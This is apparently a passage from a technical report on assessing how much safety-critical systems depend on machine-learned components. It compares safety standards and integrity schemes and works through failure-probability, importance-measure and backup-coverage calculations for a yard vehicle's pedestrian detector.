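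The combination of technology class and usage level determines what the developer can do. Class I technology can follow existing standards at every usage level. Class II technology at levels A1 to C needs an additional set of requirements, which the developer assembles from the later chapters on testing, architecture and monitoring. Class III technology has no accepted route at those levels. At level D, existing risk reduction methods are sufficient for every class, and the AI may continue learning in service. At levels A1 to C, all training must be finished before the system goes into use.

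A good backup therefore may not solve the developer's problem. The yard vehicle's scanner moves the detector from A1 to C, but a class III detector is ruled out at both levels. To reach level D, the developer has to show that the detector has no effect on the scanner, including on how often the scanner is needed. That would be difficult, since reducing emergency stops is one of the reasons for having a detector.

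An independent emergency shutdown may not be enough to place an AI system at level D, though developers may be tempted to read the level that generously. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) assigns level D to a system that predicts for operators how leaking hydrogen spreads through a room, because a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of it. If the shutdown acts fast enough, the AI is non-essential. But an operator who trusts a reassuring forecast might leave a leak alone until the shutdown has to act, which looks like the indirect effect described under level C. The developer would need to explain why forecasts could not mislead operators in this way, or accept the stricter requirements.

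TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives advice and examples but sets no requirements. Even its classification table is labelled as an example. The first part of its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry at the German standards body DIN. The scope includes AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop one, and conventional safety functions that protect a system containing AI, as in the yard vehicle. BSI, the British standards body, says the reason for the project is that industries have difficulty adopting AI when the existing general standards do not fully address it.

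The successor was not yet available in autumn 2026. Voting on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry (ISS, *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*). The hydrogen paper, from October, still describes the specification as under development. In the meantime, a developer can use the usage levels to organise a safety argument but cannot claim compliance with them.

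### Control categories in MIL-STD-882E

The US military's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, combines the authority of the software with the severity of the harm. LDRA, a company that sells software testing tools, quotes the reason: engineers cannot estimate the reliability of software in the way they estimate it for hardware, so they look at how much control the software has over the hardware. The five control categories are, in shortened form:

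1. **Autonomous:** the software controls hardware that could cause an accident, and nothing else can detect the problem and intervene safely.
2. **Semi-autonomous:** the software has such control, but independent safety mechanisms have time to detect the problem and intervene. The category also includes displays on which an operator must act immediately.
3. **Redundant fault tolerant:** the software issues commands that something else must complete, and there are redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition.
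4. **Influential:** the software provides safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident.
5. **No safety impact:** the software neither controls safety-significant hardware nor provides safety-significant information.

The full definition of category 3, in a presentation published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, assumes redundant sources of safety information and a response within any time-critical period. A single backup would not normally satisfy it.

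The assessor then combines the category with the severity of the worst accident to find the software criticality index, where 1 is the most demanding.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A single death counts as catastrophic. At index 1, the developer has to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. The developer need not analyse the code at index 2, or the design and code at index 3. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing more once a safety engineer has confirmed the rating. If the developer leaves out the work for index 1, the programme has to record the software's contribution to risk as high, and the programme manager must either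 pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk.

Software engineers wrote these tasks for ordinary programs. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide to US defence purchasing, says the safety process must also cover hazards from autonomy and AI. However, reading the code that runs a neural network reveals little about what the network has learned, so a developer could complete every task at index 1 and still not know when the detector misses people.

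Military guidance on fault trees is better suited to learned components. The military's software safety handbook, as quoted in another NDIA presentation, has analysts set the probability of a software error to 1 unless analysis or other assurance supports a lower figure. This is close to replacing the component with its worst output.

Users also adapt the scale locally. One U.S. Air Force test organisation changed the categories from numbers to letters and treats a "serious" risk as "high". A contractor who reports only "category B" or "high" to another part of the service may therefore cause confusion. The standard is also being revised, and an NDIA presentation from 2023 lists the steps towards a first draft of MIL-STD-882F.

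### Levels of autonomy

Other scales leave severity aside and classify AI by how much it may do without a person. Adelard, in its 2026 report for the UK nuclear regulator, proposes four levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Information | Provides information or insight that may support operators' decisions |
| Advice | Suggests actions, which operators review and must actively accept |
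| Limited control | Makes simple decisions and takes actions of limited scope without authorisation, with an operator able to intervene or veto |
| Full autonomy | Decides on and plans complex sequences of actions across several interdependent systems, probably with limited oversight |

The rating depends on the scope of the system's output, not the complexity of the calculation behind it. A system that combines face recognition with other sensors to decide whether to unlock a door has only limited control, because it can only open the door or keep it shut. Assessors have a reasonable chance of listing every way such a system could fail, although they can't predict when it will. A vehicle that plans its own route, by contrast, has full autonomy.

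An operator can often verify information from the AI against another source, but the reasons behind a suggested action are much harder to examine. The operator's trust in the AI therefore matters more at the advice level than at the information level.

The scale does not yet oblige developers to do anything. Adelard describes the levels as illustrations of how the problem grows, and accepts that a system may fit more than one. It recommends that any framework for AI assurance try out techniques at levels up to limited control before moving to full autonomy. At every level, the operator still has to choose among the report's three claims about why failure is acceptable.

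The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a similar scale with more official standing. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning applications, level 1 AI assists a person by improving their perception or helping them decide. Level 2 covers teaming between people and AI, in which the AI can act under a person's direction or work with them towards a shared goal. Level 3 AI decides and acts largely by itself, and the level is subdivided by whether a person remains as a safeguard.

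EASA uses these levels alongside the development assurance levels, and the objectives an applicant must meet depend on both. A level 1 system whose failure would be catastrophic therefore still needs rigorous development, even though a pilot makes the final decision. In November 2025 the agency published its first formal regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and leaves the most autonomous systems for later.

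### Model influence and decision consequence

Medical regulators have a scale that comes closer to measuring dependence. In January 2025 draft guidance on AI in submissions for drugs and biological products, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a model's risk as a combination of model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to a decision compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be. The approach comes from a 2018 engineering standard for computer models of medical devices.

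The FDA gives the example of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. A model predicts which patients are at low risk, and those patients go home after taking the drug instead of staying under observation. The model's influence is high because it is the only basis for the decision, and if it wrongly rates a patient as low risk, that patient could have the reaction at home. The FDA therefore rates the overall risk as high.

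In another example, an AI system checks the volume of medicine in every vial on a production line. A wrong volume could also harm a patient, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample of vials from each batch before release. This sampling reduces the model's influence even though it does not cover every vial, so the FDA rates the risk as medium. For a dependence rating, the assessor would also want to know whether the sampling could miss a few wrongly filled vials. If it could, and one was enough to cause harm, the AI would still be essential.

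The higher the rating, the more evidence the sponsor should provide that the model is credible for its intended use, with stricter performance criteria and fuller documentation. The guidance is not binding, and its scale rates the model's part in one decision. It does not require the other evidence to be independent of the model. For example, two tests that rely on the same faulty blood sample would reduce the model's influence but give the patient little protection.

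### The yard vehicle on several scales

None of these scales was written for freight yards, and the aviation and medical ones apply only by analogy. Rating one detector on all of them still shows how the scales differ. The table assumes that a pedestrian the detector misses could die, and that the scanner has its own wiring and acts in time.

| Scale | Without the scanner | With the scanner | What moves the rating |
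|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence rating | Essential | Important | Independent protection |
| TR 5469 usage level | A1 | C | Role in the safety function |
| MIL-STD-882E | Category 1, index 1 | Category 2, index 1 | Authority and severity |
| Aviation assurance level | B | D, if the scanner is B | Severity and independence |
| Adelard's autonomy levels | Limited control | Limited control | Authority |
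| FDA model risk | High influence, high consequence | Lower influence, high consequence | Other evidence and severity |

The scanner doesn't change the autonomy level, because the detector has the same authority in both vehicles. It can slow the vehicle down or let it carry on without anyone's approval. An assessor can use authority to judge how many kinds of failure to consider, but not to determine what would happen after one of them.

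On the military scale, adding the scanner changes the control category from 1 to 2. Where a death is possible, both categories lead to index 1, so the developer must do the same work with or without the scanner. This is partly reasonable, because a single backup can be out of order when it is needed. To reach index 2, the developer would have to meet the conditions for category 3, probably with a second independent way of stopping the vehicle. But a programme manager who looks only at the index would see no reason to buy the scanner, even though it could save lives.

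The aviation scale gives the most credit for an independent scanner. Under it, one pedestrian's death is classed as hazardous, so the detector would be level B if it were the only protection. When the detector misses a pedestrian, a level B scanner limits the effect to an abrupt stop, which is classed as minor, so the detector can be level D. Most of the development effort then moves to the scanner. If the scanner is wrongly judged to be independent, people would be relying on a detector that had to meet 26 objectives instead of 69.

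If the engineers now let the detector set the size of the scanner's zone, as in the earlier example, the detector becomes essential again, returns to usage level A1 and control category 1, and loses its aviation credit. Its autonomy level might well stay the same, so a company that tracked only autonomy could miss a change that removed the vehicle's last protection against the detector's mistakes.

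The FDA's drug example shows the opposite problem. The model only gives advice, so it would sit near the bottom of Adelard's scale and at EASA's level 1, yet it is essential if doctors follow its advice and nothing else would catch a mistake.

Ratings can't be reliably converted from one scale to another, because a rating on one leaves out information that another needs. It is better for the assessor to keep the failure analysis and derive each rating from it separately. None of the scales gives the share of risk that comes from the detector, which numerical importance measures are designed to estimate.

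### Does AI need its own integrity level?

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) interprets the existing entry on AI in IEC 61508 as advising against AI at SIL 2 and above because AI can make software harder to understand, predict and verify. The paper found that ISO 26262 was the only safety standard that allows AI, and only because it does not mention AI.

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, read the entry more narrowly. Its full title is "Artificial intelligence / fault correction", and the explanation elsewhere in the standard describes software that predicts and corrects faults while the system is running. They argue that the entry was meant for control systems that change themselves unpredictably in response to a fault, not for controllers that use AI from the start. Their reading fits the text, but the concerns listed in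 the 2022 paper apply to a neural network whatever its job is. IEC 61508 also doesn't ban techniques it marks "not recommended", but a developer who uses one must justify it and agree the justification with the assessor. The standard is being revised, and the German draft of its first part, DIN's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), was open for comment until 28 January 2026.

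Braband and Schäbe, of Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, argue that AI doesn't need a new kind of SIL. Hazard analysis treats a control system as a black box, and a wrong output does the same harm whether the box contains relays, ordinary code or a network, so the usual analysis still determines the SIL. Only the assessment has to change, because a trained model makes statistical errors, and these errors and the hardware failures together must stay within the permitted failure rate.

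They demonstrate this with a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement. At SIL 1, a safety function that acts on demand may fail dangerously in at most 10% of cases. They give half of this to the hardware and half to the AI. The AI's share has to cover both its misclassifications and the uncertainty from learning on a limited sample:

0.05 = α + 2γ

α is the probability of a dangerous misclassification, and γ is the probability that an estimated value lies outside its confidence limit. γ appears twice because the system has to estimate both the average and the spread of the measurements. The paper sets α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125, which gives half of the total budget to α. At SIL 4 the total budget is 0.0001, so the same split would leave 0.00005 for dangerous misclassifications by the AI.

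The arithmetic depends on Braband and Schäbe's assumption that the measurements follow a normal distribution, which is why they call the example academic. Nobody knows the corresponding distribution for images of pedestrians. Without it, the developer would have to rely on experience in service. Braband and Schäbe put the requirement at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, figures they consider hard to reach.

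*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) proposes an "AI-SIL" in addition to the ordinary safety integrity level (SIL). Existing standards require more rigorous work as the risk rises, but they don't account for the complexity of the AI's task. A network that reads a single pressure gauge could have the same SIL as one that interprets a busy street, although the second is far harder to get right and to test. Diemert and colleagues judge complexity by how varied the inputs are and how much uncertainty about the correct output remains once the input is known. They combine this with the ordinary SIL to produce the AI-SIL, which the developer uses to select suitable methods of development and verification. The paper includes examples from cars, aviation and medicine.

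Both sides begin with hazard analysis and an ordinary SIL, but they differ over what a level should certify. For Braband and Schäbe it remains a limit on the probability of dangerous failure. That makes it meaningful, but leaves no way to show that most neural networks meet it. An AI-SIL gives developers a list of training and testing methods they can apply now, though no one has shown that following a given list brings a network's failure rate below a given figure. A buyer who sees "AI-SIL 4" could easily take it for evidence of one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours, when it means only that the developer followed the most demanding list.

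The car industry may get a numerical target for AI. According to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a Chinese state media report, China is leading work on an international standard together with experts from the United States. Li Bo, a researcher at the Chinese automotive standards institute, gave a limit for autonomous driving of one incident in 10,000 operating hours, which the standard would divide among the AI subsystems. This division is close to the budget approach of Braband and Schäbe. The overall limit is ten times weaker than the upper limit for SIL 1, and testers could check it with about 30,000 failure-free hours, or 300 hours each for a hundred cars. Whether it is strict enough depends on what counts as an incident, which could range from a needless stop to a collision.

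Braband and Schäbe see two ways to avoid the problem. Either the AI's mistakes have no critical consequences, or a sufficiently simple conventional system with the required SIL checks every dangerous decision and can block it. The yard vehicle uses a cruder form of the second method, in which the scanner has the SIL and the detector needs none. They also suggest that assistance systems normally need no SIL if a person can always override them, but this is less convincing because people often intervene too late.

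They set a small challenge for anyone who wants to use AI without such protection. The developer receives points on a plane, already sorted into two groups, and may choose any method to classify new ones. The developer must then make a safety argument that satisfies a recognised standard, using only assumptions that somebody can check in practice. This task would presumably rate as simple on the Diemert scale, since each input is just two numbers. The developer would still have to show that future points will come from the same source as the training set, and assigning an integrity level, old or new, cannot provide that evidence.

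## Calculating dependence from failure probabilities

Two learned components can both be rated "important" even if one is much better protected than the other. To tell them apart, an assessor has to estimate how often a failure would get past the protection and hurt somebody.

### The basic formula

In the yard, a demand is an occasion when a person is in the vehicle's path and the vehicle has to slow down or stop. Let d be the number of demands per hour. On each demand the detector has a probability p of a dangerous miss, which means that it fails to report the person until it is too late for the driving program to brake. Dangerous misses therefore happen d × p times an hour on average. The scanner keeps a share c of them from causing harm (the coverage), and the rest end in an accident:

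harmful failure rate = d × p × (1 − c)

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 2 demands an hour, the detector dangerously misses one person in a thousand, and coverage is 99%. The accident rate is 2 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002 an hour, or one accident in 50,000 hours. Without the scanner, coverage is zero and there is an accident every 500 hours. If the vehicle works 4,000 hours a year, the scanner lengthens the average interval between accidents from about six weeks to twelve and a half years. An operator with fifty of these vehicles would still expect four accidents a year.

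The probability p applies to a whole encounter with a person, not to a single camera image. The coverage figure is the share of the detector's *misses* that the scanner makes up for, which may differ from the share of all pedestrians that the scanner would stop for.

The formula does not shorten the testing that low failure rates require if coverage has to be measured on real misses. By the 3/n rule, showing directly that the accident rate is at most 0.00002 an hour takes 150,000 hours without an accident. With the formula, showing that p is at most 0.001 takes only 3,000 demands without a miss, or 1,500 hours, but showing that coverage is at least 99% takes 300 misses, all caught by the scanner. The detector produces a dangerous miss only once in 500 hours, so collecting 300 real ones would also take 150,000 hours.

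Engineers can save time only by producing misses artificially, for example by switching off the detector and sending dummies across the yard. But this tests the scanner on pedestrians in general, and the formula needs the scanner's performance on pedestrians the detector misses. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call the plan of estimating the two factors separately "illusory", because coverage depends on which mistakes the learned component makes.

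### Adding a common cause

Suppose now that the engineers measured the 99% coverage in clear weather, and that 5% of the detector's misses happen in fog so thick that it blinds the scanner too. The scanner catches none of those and 99% of the others. The share of misses that cause harm is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, and the rate is

2 × 0.001 × 0.0595 = 0.00012 an hour,

about six times higher than before. Coverage over all weather is 94%, and about five in six of the remaining accidents happen in fog.

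| Version | Accidents per hour | Hours between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| No scanner | 0.002 | 500 |
| Scanner, no common cause | 0.00002 | 50,000 |
| Scanner, 5% of misses in blinding fog | 0.00012 | 8,400 |
| The same, with a scanner that never fails in clear weather | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| The original scanner, 1% of misses in blinding fog | 0.00004 | 25,000 |

When failures have a common cause, a better scanner of the same type helps little. Even a scanner that never failed in clear weather would leave one accident every 10,000 hours. The operator would prevent more accidents by stopping work in thick fog or adding a sensor that fog does not affect.

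The fault tree needs a separate basic event for the blinding fog, with a probability of 0.00005 per demand. This event forms a cut set alone, as brake failure does. An analyst who leaves it out and multiplies the detector's failure probability by the scanner's will get the lower rate of 0.00002 and can't detect the error from the arithmetic. The 5% is also difficult to estimate, because even a hundred misses would include only about five in blinding fog.

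### Two measures of importance

Nuclear engineers have long used importance measures to rank the parts of a plant by their effect on risk. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined such measures for the US nuclear regulator, and the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum had proposed one in 1969. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, give the definitions. Both of the measures below start by assuming that the component always fails. If R is the accident rate, then

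Birnbaum importance = R(component always fails) − R(component never fails)

risk achievement worth = R(component always fails) ÷ R(component as it is)

Birnbaum importance is also the rate at which the risk R rises with the component's failure probability. The next table gives both for the detector, assuming that a missed pedestrian is the only way an accident can happen and that there is no common cause.

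| | No scanner | With scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per hour, detector as it is | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| Accidents per hour, detector always misses | 2 | 0.02 |
| Accidents per hour, detector never misses | 0 | 0 |
| Birnbaum importance, per hour | 2 | 0.02 |
| Risk achievement worth | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Adding the scanner makes the vehicle a hundred times safer, but only Birnbaum importance changes. Risk achievement worth is the risk with the detector failed divided by the risk with it operating normally, and the scanner reduces both by the same factor. The ratio stays at 1/p, where p is the probability that the detector misses a person, so it is 1,000 for any detector that misses one person in a thousand.

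In *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications*, Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta (2018) prove that a component's risk achievement worth can be no higher than 1/p. They give the example of a plant whose only safety feature fails one time in ten, so its risk achievement worth is 10. Adding a backup that works half the time halves the risk but leaves the ratio at 10. If the owner instead halves the risk by making the original feature fail half as often, the ratio rises to 20. Vrbanić and colleagues treat the rise as a warning that the plant relies heavily on one very good part. The ratio is a poor guide to whether a backup has reduced dependence, but it is useful for deciding which parts need careful maintenance, because it measures how much the risk would rise if a part lost its current reliability.

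The value stays at exactly 1,000 only if there is no other route to an accident. Suppose the brakes also fail once in 100,000 demands. Fitting the scanner then lowers the detector's risk achievement worth from 990 to 500, which understates a hundredfold improvement. It also raises the brakes' value from 990 to 50,000, although the brakes have not changed.

In *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, Laitonen and Niemelä of the Finnish nuclear regulator show the same effect in a pumping system. Adding a second pump and valve cut the system's failure probability from 0.0101 to 0.0000211. The pipe was unchanged, but its risk achievement worth rose from 99 to 47,400. Its Birnbaum importance stayed at 1, while the first pump's fell from 1 to 0.0011. They recommend plotting each component's failure probability against its Birnbaum importance, which they interpret as the safety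 margin left if the component fails. Improving a component moves it along the failure probability axis, and adding protection moves it along the Birnbaum importance axis.

Birnbaum's measure ignores the component's own failure probability, p. This is an advantage for a dependence rating, because making a detector more accurate does not make the vehicle less dependent on it, though Haugen and Rausand remark that it may be a weakness of the measure. To estimate accidents, the assessor multiplies the importance by p.

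A combined figure can still hide the fact that a component is essential for one hazard. Suppose 1% of demands come from people walking into the side of a trailer, where the scanner does not reach and only the detector protects them. The detector's Birnbaum importance for that hazard alone is then 0.02 an hour, the same as for all the people ahead of the vehicle, whom the scanner also protects. The two add up to 0.04, which looks reassuring next to the original 2, even though the detector is essential for people beside the trailers. The assessor should therefore calculate the importance separately for each hazard.

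Any cut-off between "high" and "low" importance is partly a convention. The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) that some applications rated a component as highly significant if its risk achievement worth exceeded 100, while others used different thresholds. By the threshold of 100, the detector is highly significant with or without the scanner. The committee did not know how any of these thresholds related to the actual frequency of accidents. It also warned that importance values depend on how complete the risk model is, and that several components can matter as a group even if none matters individually.

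### Why two failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the detector misses one person in a thousand, and a second, equally complex system watching the same scene also misses one in a thousand. The chance that both miss the same person is usually higher than one in a million, the product of the two rates, even when separate teams have built the systems. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain why in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Some demands are harder than others, and if one system fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so the other system is more likely to fail too.

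A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Say that 99% of pedestrians are easy and neither system ever misses them, while 1% are hard and each system misses a tenth of those. Each system then misses 0.01 × 0.1, or one person in a thousand, as before. Even if the two fail independently on any given hard pedestrian, they both miss 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times more often than the simple product suggests. In general,

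P(both fail) = pA × pB + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the same demands are hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby report that experiments have repeatedly found such dependence. A second system can still help a great deal, as it does here, but engineers rarely know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it.

### A simple backup that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this for one kind of backup. Their work began with the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary channel contains about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults, so its target was at most one failure per thousand demands. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer could plausibly claim that it contains no design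 faults.

Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a demand, and let pB be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does, so the system fails whenever A fails and B is imperfect. B's design determines whether it is imperfect, and this is the same for every demand, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on a particular demand. The two events are therefore independent once pA and pB are known, and their probabilities can be multiplied.

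*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) compares this to drawing balls from two urns. One urn holds every demand the system could receive, with a black ball for each one that A fails on. The other holds every program that B's developers might have written, with a black ball for each faulty one. The colour of the ball drawn from one urn does not affect the draw from the other.

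The result depends on several assumptions:

- Either channel can bring the system to a safe state without the other, and they share very little equipment.
- B is perfect with respect to the real safety requirement, and not merely to what its specification happens to contain.
- The calculation covers design faults only. Engineers have to add failures from worn or broken hardware separately.
- The assessor knows pA and pB.

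The last assumption never quite holds, because both figures are estimates and a doubt about one can spread to the other. If A fails in a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the assessor may suspect that B's developers misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C that something defeats both channels, and assuming that the system then always fails. The bound becomes

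C + (1 − C) × pA × pB,

which is very nearly C + pA × pB when C is small.

For a well-designed system, they suggest 0.00001 for C, 0.001 for pA and 0.01 for pB. The total is 0.00001 + 0.00001 = 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 demands. If the yard vehicle's detector and scanner met the assumptions and had the same figures, 2 demands an hour would give 0.00004 accidents an hour, or one in 25,000 hours.

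Half of that total comes from C, so improving the channels soon brings little further benefit. Reducing both pA and pB to 0.0001 would lower their product to one in a hundred million, but the system's figure would fall only from 0.00002 to 0.00001. The value of C is largely a convention. In UK nuclear work, the recommended lower limit on an assessor's probability for common-cause faults is one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby say that this can be read as a warning against claims of extreme reliability, or as a sign that their way of handling the doubts is too crude for systems that need extreme reliability.

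They also describe a method that replaces C with stated confidence levels. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that pB is below 0.0001 can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in a hundred million demands. The method multiplies the two failure bounds and adds the two doubts, 5% and 10%. The resulting doubt of up to 15% is large for such a strong claim.

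In the yard calculation, a 1% probability of imperfection has the same effect as 99% coverage, but it means something different. With 99% coverage, the scanner fails to stop the vehicle for one in every hundred missed people. With a 1% probability of imperfection, there is a 99% chance that the scanner's design is flawless and stops the vehicle for every missed person, and a 1% chance that it has a fault. Every vehicle built to that design would have the same fault, so an operator with a large fleet would probably see no accidents from this cause, but could see many.

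### Whether anyone can claim perfection

The value of pB is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. The evidence for a low value comes from a simple design, mathematical proof that the design meets its requirement, and tests without a failure. A single failure ends the claim. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for thoroughly analysed software, but they acknowledged in 2012 that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities.

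Testing adds less to this judgement than one might expect, since a program that has never failed may be perfect or may fail only extremely rarely. In the worst case that Zhao and colleagues considered, even an unlimited number of successful tests did not increase confidence in perfection. They therefore relax the claim to "quasi-perfect", meaning that the channel's failure probability on a demand is below some tiny number ε. If pB is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound is

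ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

The extra term allows for the possibility that B's few failures fall on exactly the demands where A fails.

In Zhao and colleagues' example, a reactor might need its protection system twice a year for 50 years, so an ε of one in ten thousand gives 99% confidence that there will be no failure in its lifetime. The yard vehicle would need its protection every half hour of operation, or 80,000 times in ten years, so the same confidence would require a much lower ε, about one in eight million.

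A design can also implement a wrong requirement flawlessly. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus that stalled repeatedly on 12 May 1997. A monitor was programmed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign of a failed data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset the connection, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, so proving its software correct would not have prevented the blackout.

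Flight 903 also shows a drawback of adding a second channel. If either channel can trigger the safe response, either can trigger it unnecessarily, so false alarms become more likely. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add the risk from false alarms to the risk from missed dangers before judging whether a monitor is worthwhile. For the yard vehicle, a false alarm means a sudden stop and perhaps a load thrown off a trailer, which is much less serious than blank displays in a stalling aircraft.

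A second neural network cannot serve as B, because nobody can credibly claim that it is perfect. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the result only to guards that use no machine learning to perceive their surroundings or to act. They see no feasible way to show that failures are independent in other combinations.

### How training can change coverage

Coverage may change even if nobody alters the scanner. Suppose the detector's 1,000 misses in a million demands are of two kinds. In 980 cases, a person is straight ahead in poor light, and the scanner stops the vehicle in time every time. In the other 20, a person steps out from between parked trailers, so close that the scanner stops the vehicle in time in only half the cases. The scanner therefore compensates for 990 of the 1,000 misses, which gives the 99% coverage used above.

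The engineers now retrain the detector on night-time images. Misses in poor light fall from 980 to 80, but the 20 misses between the trailers remain, so total misses fall from 1,000 to 100. The scanner still fails to save 10 people. Coverage therefore falls from 99% to 90%, and the accident rate stays at 0.00002 an hour. An assessor who kept the old coverage figure would have reported 0.000002, which is ten times too low. If the retraining had also raised the misses between trailers from 20 to 30, total misses would still have fallen by a factor of about nine, but accidents would have risen by half.

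Birnbaum importance also changes, from 0.02 to 0.2 per hour. It is independent of how often the detector misses only if the mix of misses stays the same.

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They trained a neural network to drive a car in the CARLA driving simulator and saved it at five stages of training. They paired each version with the same safety monitor, a conventional program that used lidar to track objects ahead and braked hard when a collision was close.

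Each version drove 2,400 simulated trips, covering 150 routes at four traffic levels with four random variations of each. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same trip with the monitor but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, so both runs reached the same dangerous moment. The monitor's coverage was the share of crashes it prevented. The table shows the results in the lightest traffic.

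| Stage of training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per 100 km without the monitor | 95 | 50 | 66 | 54 | 29 |
| Coverage of the monitor | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| Crashes per 100 km with the monitor | 22.8 | 12.0 | 20.5 | 15.1 | 12.5 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the network's own crashes fell by 42%, from 50 to 29, but the car with the monitor became slightly less safe. The monitor prevented 38 crashes at stage 2 and 16.5 at stage 5, so the number it failed to prevent rose from 12 to 12.5. Training had removed more than half of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, but had not reduced the number that it couldn't.

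The effect was larger with twice as many vehicles on the road, where the stage 5 network crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 network when driving alone but 18% more often with the monitor. Averaged over all four traffic levels, the monitored car crashed 15.4 times per 100 km at stage 2 and 17.4 times at stage 5. Assuming that coverage stayed at its stage 2 level would have led to a prediction of 10.7 crashes per 100 km at stage 5, which is 39% too low.

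Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, such as the rise from 12.0 to 12.5, because each version made only 600 trips at each traffic level and each trip could end in at most one crash. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the fall in coverage from 76% to 57%, and the monitored car was less safe at stage 5 than at stage 2 at all four traffic levels.

The experiment is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The simulated car crashed every few kilometres even at its best, and a mature vehicle might behave differently. The set-up also left out accidents that the monitor might cause by braking unnecessarily, so adding the monitor always made the car safer. Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the problem can occur, and conclude that a safety argument must not rely on it being rare.

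A perfect backup would not have this problem, because it would catch every failure whatever the mix. The yard vehicle's scanner is not perfect, since people can step out too close for the vehicle to stop in time. The engineers could claim possible perfection only for people who enter the scanner's zone beyond the stopping distance, and would have to count the others separately.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that, for ordinary monitors, developers have to assess the learned component and its monitor together after every change to the component. This is far more work than testing each alone, especially for a company that retrains its network every few weeks. They also suggest that training the network on the monitor's alerts could worsen the drop in coverage, because the network would learn to avoid the situations the monitor can already detect.

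## Deciding whether a safe fallback exists

Coverage can be high only if the system has somewhere safe to go when the learned component fails. An assessor can check this before estimating any probabilities, by asking five questions about each hazard:

1. Is there a safe state?
2. Can the system reach it from every state in which it operates?
3. Can it get there in time?
4. Can it get there without information that only the learned component supplies?
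5. Can it stay there until somebody has dealt with the problem?

A single "no" means the fallback does not cover that hazard in at least some situations. The learned component is then essential, unless another independent protection covers the hazard.

The yard vehicle does well on most of these. It can brake to a standstill anywhere on its route without the detector. If springs apply the brakes and electric power holds them off, the vehicle also stays stopped when its battery runs flat. The assessor should still walk the route and look for places where standing still is dangerous, such as a rail crossing or a fire lane. Moving the route away from such places is easier than building a fallback that first drives clear of them. The remaining question is time, which requires a calculation.

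### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

A vehicle can do harm because it moves, so stopping it removes most of the danger. Other systems become dangerous when they stop working, so engineers can't use shutdown as a fallback.

| System | If the controller simply switches off | Nearest safe state | What has to work until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard vehicle | It rolls on unless the brakes come on | Standing still | The brakes |
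| Aircraft in flight | Sooner or later it goes out of control | Standing on the ground after a landing | Flight controls and navigation, perhaps for hours |
| Two-legged robot | It falls, possibly onto someone | Sitting or lying down | Balance control, for a few seconds |
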